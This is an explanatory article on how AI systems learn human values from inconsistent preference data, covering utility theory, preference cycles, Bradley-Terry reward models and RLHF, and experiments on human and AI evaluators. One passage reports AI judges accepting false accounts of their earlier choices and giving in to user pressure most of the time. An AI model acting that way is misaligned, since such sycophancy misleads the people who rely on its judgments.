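# Learning human values from inconsistent or irrational preference data

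## What are inconsistent preferences, and why do they matter to an AI?

Preference learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system works out what people want from their choices, their ratings, and the answers they mark as better. It shapes much of the way chatbots respond. Most methods in the field assume that one stable ranking of the options produces this evidence, and that people's behaviour reflects the ranking more or less faithfully. But people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, answer differently when the wording or the set of options changes, and regret what they picked. Their preferences are then inconsistent, meaning that no single ranking fits all of them, but a system built to find a ranking will still produce one and act on it.

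### Preferences, rankings and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's own evaluation of one thing relative to another, which places it in the mind. Another tradition, strong in economics, reads preferences off behaviour. Ahmed's philosophical essay *Rational choice* takes this approach, under which a person prefers A to B if she would take A when B was the only alternative. The two accounts usually agree, but when they differ an AI has a problem, because most of what it observes is behaviour.

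Theorists call a set of preferences a ranking only if it meets certain conditions. *Completeness* means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Even this is demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, but who is not indifferent either. *Transitivity* means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A further condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, means that whether someone picks A over B does not depend on whether C is also available.

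A *utility function* gives each option a number, such that the preferred option always has the higher number. Only the order of the numbers counts here, so 3, 2, 1 and 300, 7, 0 describe the same preferences. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive, a result found in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of economics notes from Columbia University. Building one is easy when both conditions hold: score each option by counting how many options it is at least as good as. When somebody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it is impossible. The numbers would have to satisfy

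u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A),

and chaining these together gives u(A) > u(A). No number is greater than itself, and collecting more data does not help.

This is why so much theory assumes transitivity. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, points out that many economic models need it to derive utilities from preferences, although critics have attacked the assumption for more than seventy years. Philosophers and economists still dispute whether a person with cyclic preferences is making a mistake, but in either case no assignment of utilities can match those preferences.

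### Four kinds of inconsistency

Cycles tend to appear when options differ in several ways and a different one decides each comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopper looking at three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. In each comparison, only one difference matters to her. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. Each judgment is reasonable on its own, but together they form a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper on training language models, offers the same explanation for cycles in people's judgments of AI output.

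A preference can also depend on context. The standard example is a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, which Michael Otsuka retold in a comment on a blog post, Bertram (2004), *It’s all very well in theory but it doesn’t work in practice*. A waitress offers Morgenbesser apple or blueberry pie, and he orders apple. When she comes back to say that there is also cherry pie, he switches to blueberry. The joke works because the cherry pie gives him no reason to switch from apple to blueberry. But some choices with exactly this structure are sensible. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. Her choices are consistent if the options are described more precisely, as "the last piece of fruit" and "one piece of fruit out of two". An observer who records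 only "apple" and "no apple" will see a contradiction, because the record omits what other fruit was in the bowl.

The menu of options is only one kind of context that can affect people's choices. According to *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, the same person may give different feedback depending on her mood, the examples she has just seen and how the question is framed. If the way a question is asked affects the answer, an AI that learns by asking has some influence over the answers it gets.

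Another kind of inconsistency is a preference that reverses over time. Ahmed describes a drinker who wants exactly one glass of wine when she considers every possible amount. At a party, the host offers her a glass and, if she accepts, offers a second. When the choice is between stopping at one and having two, she always has two. So she ends up with either no wine or two glasses, never the one she wanted. If she can foresee this, she will gladly let the host limit her to one glass, although the only obstacle to having one was her own later choice. Ahmed uses the case to make a point about menus, but it also illustrates a plan that someone abandons when the time comes to carry it out. An ordinary change of taste is easier for a learner to handle than the drinker's alternation between two preferences. If someone stops liking sweet wine in her forties, the learner can rely on recent evidence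 of her new preferences.

Finally, what people say they want may conflict with what they do. *Aggregation* describes a smart pantry that monitors what its owner eats. Whenever there are Doritos, she takes them, so the system infers that she prefers them. On Ahmed's definition, this is correct, because taking the Doritos is what it means to prefer them. On the mental definition, she may prefer healthier food and take the Doritos out of habit, in which case the inference is wrong and the pantry will keep buying Doritos.

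These kinds of inconsistency overlap, and the drinker could fit two or three of them. It helps to separate them because they need different remedies. For example, better descriptions of the options would resolve the inconsistency in Erna's choice about the apple, but not the one in the ornaments example.

### Random error and pooled answers

These inconsistencies differ from random error. Someone who prefers tea to coffee will sometimes press the wrong button on the machine, but over a hundred mornings their preference for tea will be plain. When someone's preferences form a cycle, however, more observations only make the cycle clearer.

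The usual way to model slips is to suppose that each option has a fixed value to the person, and that she perceives this value plus a random disturbance each time she chooses. Her choices then vary in a recognisable pattern, even though the values stay the same. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) study a model of noisy choice with a single testable implication, called moderate transitivity. Roughly, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is less frequent. This allows occasional contradictory choices but rules out a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

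The effect of tiredness is not random in this sense. *Aggregation* cites studies in which doctors' prescribing shifts systematically over the day as fatigue builds up. Averaging decisions from many late afternoons gives a precise estimate of what tired doctors do, but it doesn't remove the effect of fatigue.

A cycle can also come from a group in which nobody has one. This is the Condorcet paradox, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who discovered it. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on the mathematics of the subject, give a version with three people comparing three answers. Relabelled, it looks like this:

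| Person | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Suppose Ann and Cleo prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. Their pooled answers form a cycle, with two-thirds support for each preference, even though each person's own preferences are consistent.

Training data for AI usually comes from many people, so a cycle in the data does not prove that anybody is confused. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a cycle came from one person or several. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two answers at a time cannot reveal the mix of preferences in a varied group, and that this takes rankings of three or more. The distinction matters a great deal in practice, because a cycle that comes from Ann, Ben and Cleo together raises the voting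 problem of how to weigh three people's wishes fairly, while a cycle in one person's preferences means that her own wishes conflict.

### How an AI learns what people want

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system a reward, a numerical score for what it does, and trains it to earn as much as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses a person's behaviour to find the reward she seems to be pursuing. In the version that Zeng and colleagues present, the probability that the person takes an action rises exponentially with its reward, and the learner looks for the reward function that makes her observed behaviour most likely. The method assumes she is consistent, in that one reward function lies behind everything she did, and it treats whatever does not fit as noise. It also requires the learner to know everything she could have done instead, which Zeng and colleagues list as a limitation.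 For example, a learner that doesn't know the fruit bowl was empty will misread Erna's choice.

For chatbots, developers more often ask for *pairwise comparisons*. An evaluator, the person whose judgments the AI learns from, sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer drafts a polite apology, while the other suggests saying that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Comparisons like this cost less than having experts write model answers. But each record contains only a winner and a loser, so it looks the same whether the evaluator had a firm opinion or found the answers impossible to compare. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such records as ground truth, since evaluators work under time pressure, their instructions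 may be ambiguous, and they may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that the evaluator chooses A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of about 0.85 gives 70%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The formula follows from the "fixed value plus random disturbance" picture if the disturbances are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of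 the Stanford textbook, traces the idea to Thurstone's 1927 work on perception, Luce's 1959 choice axiom and McFadden's 1974 econometrics.

Because each answer has one score, the formula builds in a strict form of transitivity, in which odds multiply along a chain. If someone picks A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 in each case, so they must pick A over C at odds of 49 to 9, or about 84% of the time. The formula also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the odds between A and B depend only on their two scores. *Conclusion* names the classic failure, the red bus and the blue bus. A commuter drives half the time and takes the red bus half the time. If a blue bus that differs only in its paint is added, the formula, extended to three options, has to keep the car and the red bus at equal odds, so it predicts a third for each vehicle.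 A real commuter would presumably still drive half the time. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that the independence assumption can lead training to favour answers that people do not prefer, with egregious results when developers change the format of the questions or the learning algorithm.

A *reward model* is a learned function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts it until the scores, put through the Bradley–Terry formula, make the evaluators' recorded choices as probable as possible. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, then uses the reward model in place of the evaluators. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, explains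 that this approach is attractive because nobody has to write down a formula for a good answer, which is hard to do in many domains.

The evaluators' contradictions are no longer visible at this last stage, because the chatbot is trained to maximize a number, and numerical rankings are always transitive. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that a single reward determines human preference. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as the predominant model in RLHF and finds that several proposed alternatives also assume transitivity. Zeng and colleagues point out that direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, also relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, so skipping the separate reward model does not avoid the issue.

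### One person, three drafts

Suppose an assistant writes three drafts of a reply to a difficult email, and one person compares them two at a time on many occasions.

| Comparison | Her choices |
| --- | --- |
| A against B | A 70%, B 30% |
| B against C | B 70%, C 30% |
| C against A | C 60%, A 40% |

If these are her true rates, small samples can't explain the pattern. Her choices are partly random, since she does not answer the same way every time, but randomness around a fixed ranking can't explain the whole pattern either. Given the first two rows, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that she will choose A over C 84% of the time, but she does so 40% of the time. Her majority choices fail even the much weaker requirement of fitting some order. She chooses A over B, B over C and C over A more often than not, yet a reward model must give each draft a single score.

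Ten consistent people could have produced the same table. If four of them rank the drafts A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A and three rank them C, A, B, then seven prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C and six prefer C to A. One person could also have produced the table if she has a clear ranking on any given day but her ranking varies between days. The percentages alone are not enough to distinguish these cases from a person who is torn in the same way each time she compares the drafts.

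## How inconsistent are people in practice?

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) listed seven earlier experiments, none of which had found a significant violation of transitivity. Tversky therefore designed a set of options to produce cyclic preferences. He wanted to know whether an experimenter could reliably do this, not whether people's preferences are transitive in general.

### Tversky's gambles

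Tversky described how a sensible-sounding rule of thumb can produce cyclic preferences. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so when two applicants are within three IQ points of each other, she chooses the more experienced one. In a long enough row of applicants, each slightly brighter and slightly less experienced than the one before, she prefers every applicant to the next one, but she prefers the last to the first because their scores differ by more than three points.

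His gambles had the same structure:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky tested 18 Harvard students in a preliminary session and kept the eight whose answers suggested a cycle. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering their earlier answers.

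Tversky tested for *weak stochastic transitivity*, which says that anyone who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should pick A over C at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated it, always in the direction he had predicted, and for five of them the violation was statistically significant. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. In interviews afterwards, the students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

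The eight students had passed a screening test, so their choices are little evidence of how common this is. Tversky also ran a single session with 36 new students, and 13 of them met his screening criterion: they preferred the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs, and preferred e to a. Meeting the criterion doesn't prove that a student was inconsistent, because it allows one exception, and some answers that meet it fit a consistent ranking such as e, a, b, c, d. A student who tossed a coin for every choice would meet it about 16% of the time, so five or six out of 36 would be expected to meet it by chance. When Tversky made the steps in probability larger or the steps in prize smaller, the count fell to six and eight respectively. The count was therefore well above chance only when the gambles were finely tuned.

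### One ranking or several?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that even Tversky's five students may never have had a cyclic preference. Their example is a graduate student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two places to meet. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times out of 30. This violates weak stochastic transitivity. But she teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught. She therefore has three consistent rankings, one for each day, and pooling them produces a cycle, as it does with the rankings of Ann, Ben and Cleo.

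Their test asks whether some mixture of consistent rankings could have produced a person's choices. Suppose she has a ranking in mind every time she chooses, though not always the same one. Whenever it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. If A is above B 90% of the time, and B is above C 90% of the time, then both must hold at once at least 80% of the time, so she has to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In general,

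P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

and this *triangle inequality* must hold for any three options, taken in any order. With up to five options, a mixture of rankings can reproduce someone's choice rates exactly when the rates satisfy all of these inequalities. The adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. So does the person with the three email drafts, at 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1. A second adviser, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C only 70%, fails with 1.1, although she satisfies Tversky's condition. As *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* points out, passing one of the two tests does not imply passing the other.

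Regenwetter and colleagues applied the inequalities to Tversky's data and to data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, including some designed to elicit cycles. They found violations about 5% of the time, which is the rate of false positives the test would produce if there were no cycles. For Tversky's first student, the sum for the worst triples is 1.15, which is over the limit, but with only 20 choices per pair its standard error is about 0.16, so the student still passes the test.

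The choice of test also affects who counts as irrational. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a neuroscience paper by Kalenscher and colleagues, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reclassified the participants, arguing that the paper's own index of intransitivity was not based on any model of how people choose. Choices can also be unstable without being cyclic. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used the triangle inequalities to test patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe and found this pattern.

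Passing the test shows that the data can be explained without cycles, not that there were none. Suppose someone prefers A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time, and the reverse cycle the rest of the time. She never has a consistent ranking, yet her choice rates are exactly the same as the adviser's. The two women can't be distinguished by their choice rates alone, but they can be if we know where the adviser taught each day, because a learner with her timetable could predict her choices.

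### Answers that depend on the question

A mixture of rankings explains inconsistency less well when the way a question is asked predicts the answer. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described *preference reversals*, in which people choose A over B but put a higher value on B. In their gambles, A offered a good chance of a modest prize and B a small chance of a large one. Many people chose A and then set a higher price on B. The reversals mostly went in this direction, whereas random errors would go both ways about equally. They need not involve a cycle, because each way of asking could produce its own transitive ranking. This matters for AI because some developers collect comparisons and others collect ratings, and the same person could give opposite labels under the two methods.

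Slovic later concluded that people often construct a preference when somebody asks for it, out of whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper about whether evaluators' answers reflect real preferences, bring this idea to AI training data. They separate three conditions:

- **Absent preferences**, which they call non-attitudes. The evaluator has no view and answers because the task requires an answer.
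- **Constructed preferences.** She weighs real considerations, but which ones she weighs depends on the wording or the moment.
- **Genuine preferences.** Her answer stays much the same over time and across wordings, and it predicts what she does.

They add a category for mistakes in the task itself, such as not reading the answer. They would handle the other categories differently, discarding absent preferences, asking more carefully about constructed ones and training on genuine ones. They accept that some variation reflects a weak preference, as when an evaluator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, and that training on such a preference can be defensible.

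Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. The researchers called two scores inconsistent if the same person scored similar items at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involve identical chatbot answers. In the other pairs, the person may have had a good reason to give different scores. When the researchers searched more widely for similar prompts, the rate in PRISM was about 55%.

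The clearest evidence in PRISM is 44 cases in which someone scored the same exchange with the same model more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as absent preferences, 14 as constructed, four as mistakes in the task and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. But they based these classifications largely on content, so a large difference in scores for a greeting counted as an absent preference, while one for a contested question usually counted as a constructed preference. The proportions therefore depend on which exchanges people happened to score more than once. The 44 cases were also selected for being inconsistent,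 so they don't show how often people contradict themselves.

PluriHarms compared people's scores on three pairs of prompts that a single researcher had judged to make the same request in different words, and found that 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The rate ranged from 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs to 24% for the reactor prompts. Someone could reasonably read the second reactor prompt as less sinister because it includes the phrase "maximize reactor power output", but it is hard to see how that would justify a gap of 100 points.

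### What happens without the inconsistent evaluators?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent evaluators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They define inconsistency differently here, as how widely an evaluator's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, divided by how widely they varied across random sets of prompts she had scored. They then simulated panels of five people drawn from everyone, from the more consistent half, or from the less consistent half. A prompt counted as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reached the opposite verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11.

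Leaving out the less consistent half of evaluators makes the verdicts stricter, because the more consistent half scored prompts 13 points higher for harm on average. This weakens the hope that inconsistency will average out. The stricter verdicts are not necessarily closer to what people value, though, because evaluators count as more consistent when their scores vary less within a theme. An evaluator who carefully separates mild requests from grave ones will therefore count as less consistent than someone who gives every prompt in the theme a 95. The measure did not require anyone to answer the same question twice. Most evaluators' scores also varied less within themes than across random sets of prompts, so their judgments had some structure. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting the less consistent evaluators would produce a better reward model.

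### The same moral choice, days apart

A better way to measure instability is to ask many people the same question repeatedly and count the answers that stay the same as well as those that change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues did this with hypothetical kidney patients in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026). Participants saw two patients described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes, and chose which one should get the only available kidney. They did 60 comparisons per session, and six of these came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks and passed the attention checks.

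On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. Keswani and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the instability is more than random noise, but the noise model predicts it too. If someone values two patients almost equally, a small random disturbance is enough to change her answer, so her answers should flip most often in close calls even if her values never change.

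Their evidence for real change comes from a different analysis. They fitted a simple statistical model of how each person weighed the features in each session, then checked how well the same person's models agreed across sessions. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some people came to rely on fewer features. Others, among the 153 who were unstable on both measures, kept using many features but changed the weight they gave each one. For that group, AI models trained on a person's earlier choices mostly got worse at predicting her later ones. One such model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for that group than for the 147 people who were stable on both measures.

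So the design can distinguish a decision rule that drifts from a fixed rule applied with occasional errors, at least for groups of people. It can't show whether someone stopped considering a patient's drinking because they had reconsidered or because they were tired, and Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone may never reveal this. It also doesn't test for cyclic preferences.

### Would people notice if their answer changed?

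Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people online for what looked like ordinary evaluation work. Each person compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one in each pair. On some trials, the next page showed the chosen answer again and asked for a justification. On four trials per person, it showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that identified it as their choice.

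Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the rejected answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. The rate is close to that of the original 2005 "choice blindness" experiment, in which people missed 87% of swaps between photographs of faces.

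Only 21% of the justifications people wrote drew on the content of the swapped answer. In another 34.5%, people defended the answer they had really chosen, as if they remembered it, and 35.5% were too vague to trace to either answer. AI models did most of this sorting, with manual checks. Many participants may have been skimming a page they had no reason to distrust. The experiment shows that people are poor at noticing when someone changes their recorded answer, and that they sometimes argue for the replacement. It doesn't show that 91% of their choices were arbitrary, because Wu never asked them to choose again between the same two answers, a test he leaves for future work. The 91% is also not an error rate for training data, because nobody swaps the answers in normal evaluation work.

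In a separate experiment, Wu measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. He took about 160,000 comparisons from a public dataset made by the AI company Anthropic, swapped the winner and loser in up to half of them, and trained reward models of two sizes. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop few developers would notice. The average gap between its scores for the better and worse answers shrank much faster, halving at about 16% swapped labels. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%. Some of this shrinkage is expected under the Bradley–Terry formula. If people prefer A 90% of the time and 16% of the labels are swapped, A appears to win 77% of the time, so A still scores higher, but its lead falls from 2.2 to 1.2.

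Which labels Wu swapped mattered more. When he reversed the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps, the smaller model disagreed with an uncorrupted one on 40% of new comparisons, compared with 23% when he reversed the 30% with the widest gaps. Wu considers the first case more realistic because people are least consistent on close calls. But he reversed every close call, and an inconsistent person gets some of them right, so his test is harsher than ordinary inconsistency.

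He then used the corrupted models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. With half of the labels swapped at random, the chosen answer was no better than a random one, because those labels contain no information. But the corrupted model's own scores for the chosen answers kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching only those scores would wrongly think the selection was working.

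### Are AI judges more consistent?

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human evaluators, partly because they are cheaper. Wu tested fifteen such judges from 2024 and 2025. Each compared two answers, and Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted this false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. But the judges could usually see their earlier reasoning. When Wu had them give only a choice in the first round, without reasoning, four became significantly more likely to accept the false account, and one, DeepSeek-R1, went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six still almost always rejected it. Open pressure was far more effective. When Wu correctly stated a judge's choice but said that he thought the other answer was much better, the median judge gave in 91% of the time.

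Researchers have also counted cycles in AI judges' preferences, which is easy because a judge can be given as many triples of answers as the researchers want. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) counts them for long answers to questions, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) counts them for a public set of chatbot answers. A judge that decided each comparison by coin toss would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

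| AI judge | Cases with a cycle | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 7.6% | Tripathi and colleagues |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 10.8% | Tripathi and colleagues |

Tripathi and colleagues also found that replacing a third answer with a different one reversed the Llama judges' preference between the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. These models are all fairly old. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that cycles are common but worse in weaker judges, so newer models may do better.

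Much of the cycling may come from the order in which answers are presented rather than from conflicting standards. Many AI judges favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes last. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had judges compare each pair of summaries in both orders and kept only the preferences that stayed the same. At most 1.7% of the remaining triples contained a cycle, and half of the conditions had none. Some of the samples were small, and finding no cycles in 117 triples is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%. The filter probably also removes the closest comparisons, where cycles are most likely. Even so, the gap between 1.7% and 15% suggests that researchers who find a cycle should first check whether presentation order caused it.

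None of these studies reports a cycle rate for people judging the same answers, so we can't tell whether people do better or worse than the AI judges. Jahan and colleagues collected 1.3 million human preferences but give cycle rates only for the AI judges. The human figures that exist measure something else. Tversky's 13 out of 36 is a share of people, not of triples, and it comes from gambles he designed to produce cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues also warn against reading much into raw cycle counts. If someone ranks 102 items perfectly except for one reversed pair, that reversal creates one cycle when the two items are two places apart and 100 cycles when they are first and last.

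A fair comparison would give people and AI judges the same triples many times, in both orders, and apply the triangle inequalities to each group's choices. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* describes that test for both people and language models. The adviser's explanation may also apply to language models, since *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several rankings describe a model's choices better than a single one does.

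## Can behaviour alone reveal what an irrational person wants?

The experiments described so far recorded at most a few hundred choices per person. Suppose instead that an AI knew what someone would do in every possible situation, and had unlimited computing power to work out what she wants. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem*, because it removes the practical obstacles, and he considers it wide open. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives one reason why it is hard. It proves that if the AI knows nothing about how rational a person is, her complete behaviour is compatible with any set of goals.

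### A dieter eats cake

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. Her *reward* is a function that scores each action in each situation by how well it serves what she wants. Her *planner* turns that reward into behaviour, and it contains all her good judgment, biases and lapses. If R is her reward, p her planner and π her complete behaviour, then

p(R) = π.

The AI can observe the right-hand side, but neither part of the left.

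Take a dieter who never buys cake at the shop, always eats it when someone offers it at a party, and says the next morning that she wishes she hadn't. Most people would conclude that she wants to lose weight and has trouble resisting cake. But other pairs of planner and reward produce exactly the same behaviour:

| Reading | What she wants | How she decides | What an AI serving her wants would do at a party |
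| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak-willed | To lose weight | Sensibly, except when cake is in front of her | Keep cake away from her |
| Perfectly rational | To avoid cake in shops, eat it at parties and express regret the next day | Takes the action she wants most | Offer her cake |
| No goals | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule for each situation | Anything, since she doesn't care |
| Anti-rational | The opposite of whatever she does | Takes the action she wants least | Keep cake away from her (but buy it for her at the shop) |
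| Weak-willed, reversed | To gain weight | Like the weak-willed dieter, but in pursuit of the opposite of what she wants | Offer her cake |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the perfectly rational, goalless and anti-rational readings *degenerate*, and construct all three for any behaviour. The perfectly rational reading gives a score of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and its planner picks the highest-scoring action. The anti-rational reading reverses the scores, and its planner picks the lowest-scoring action. In the goalless reading, every score is 0 and the planner produces the behaviour regardless of them.

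A planner that ignores its reward also proves the general result that, for every possible reward, some planner fits the dieter's behaviour. It can be paired with any reward, such as a wish to become an astronaut, and her behaviour stays the same.

A small example shows that the possible planners don't favour the sensible answer overall. If we ignore what she says, there are four possible behaviours: she buys cake or doesn't, and eats it at parties or doesn't. Suppose she wants either to lose weight or to gain it. A planner assigns one of the four behaviours to each want, so there are 16 planners and 32 pairs of a planner and a want. Her actual behaviour fits eight of these pairs, four for each want. If all the planners were equally likely to begin with, even knowing everything she does wouldn't change the odds between the two wants. The odds can shift only if the AI already considers some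 planners more likely than others. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's principle that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption.

### Would it help to watch her in more situations?

Even when a person is perfectly rational, inverse reinforcement learning cannot fully determine her reward from her behaviour, because some changes to the reward don't affect what she should do (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). For example, paying a commuter $5 whenever she enters a station and charging her $5 whenever she leaves it doesn't change her best route.

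Observing behaviour in different environments can largely solve that problem. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that favour better actions but randomise in a known way. They proved that watching such an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments reveals the reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect which action is best.

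This works because the learner knows the planner. When the planner is unknown, new environments don't help, because π already covers all of them. Suppose the host moves the cake to another room to see whether the dieter will go and get it. If she does, both readings still fit, since she could be perfectly rational and have wanted to walk to the cake, or weak-willed and unable to resist cake even in the next room. Economists who estimate people's preferences from their decisions have a similar difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that fits any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This is much the same as the perfectly rational reading, and it can give wrong predictions once the environment changes.

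Choosing the wrong reading can lead the AI to a poor result. Suppose it can't tell whether the dieter's reward is R or the opposite of R, and the best and worst results it could bring about differ by 10 points on R. A plan that falls 3 points short of the best result on R is 7 points above the worst one, so it falls 7 points short if she wants the opposite. The two shortfalls always add up to 10, so one of them is at least 5 whatever the AI does. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result, due to Everitt and colleagues. For any plan, some reward makes the shortfall at least half as large as the largest possible shortfall.

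### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Many hypotheses usually fit the same data, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. The hypothesis that the dieter has no goals and follows a fixed rule for every situation looks complicated, so one might expect Occam's razor to eliminate it.

To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million alternating ones and zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because the program has to contain them. K(π) is the complexity of a person's behaviour, and K(p, R) is the complexity of a planner and reward together.

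Their theorem has two parts. The degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, and every pair has a reversed twin, with the opposite reward, of almost the same complexity. The proof of the first part takes three steps:

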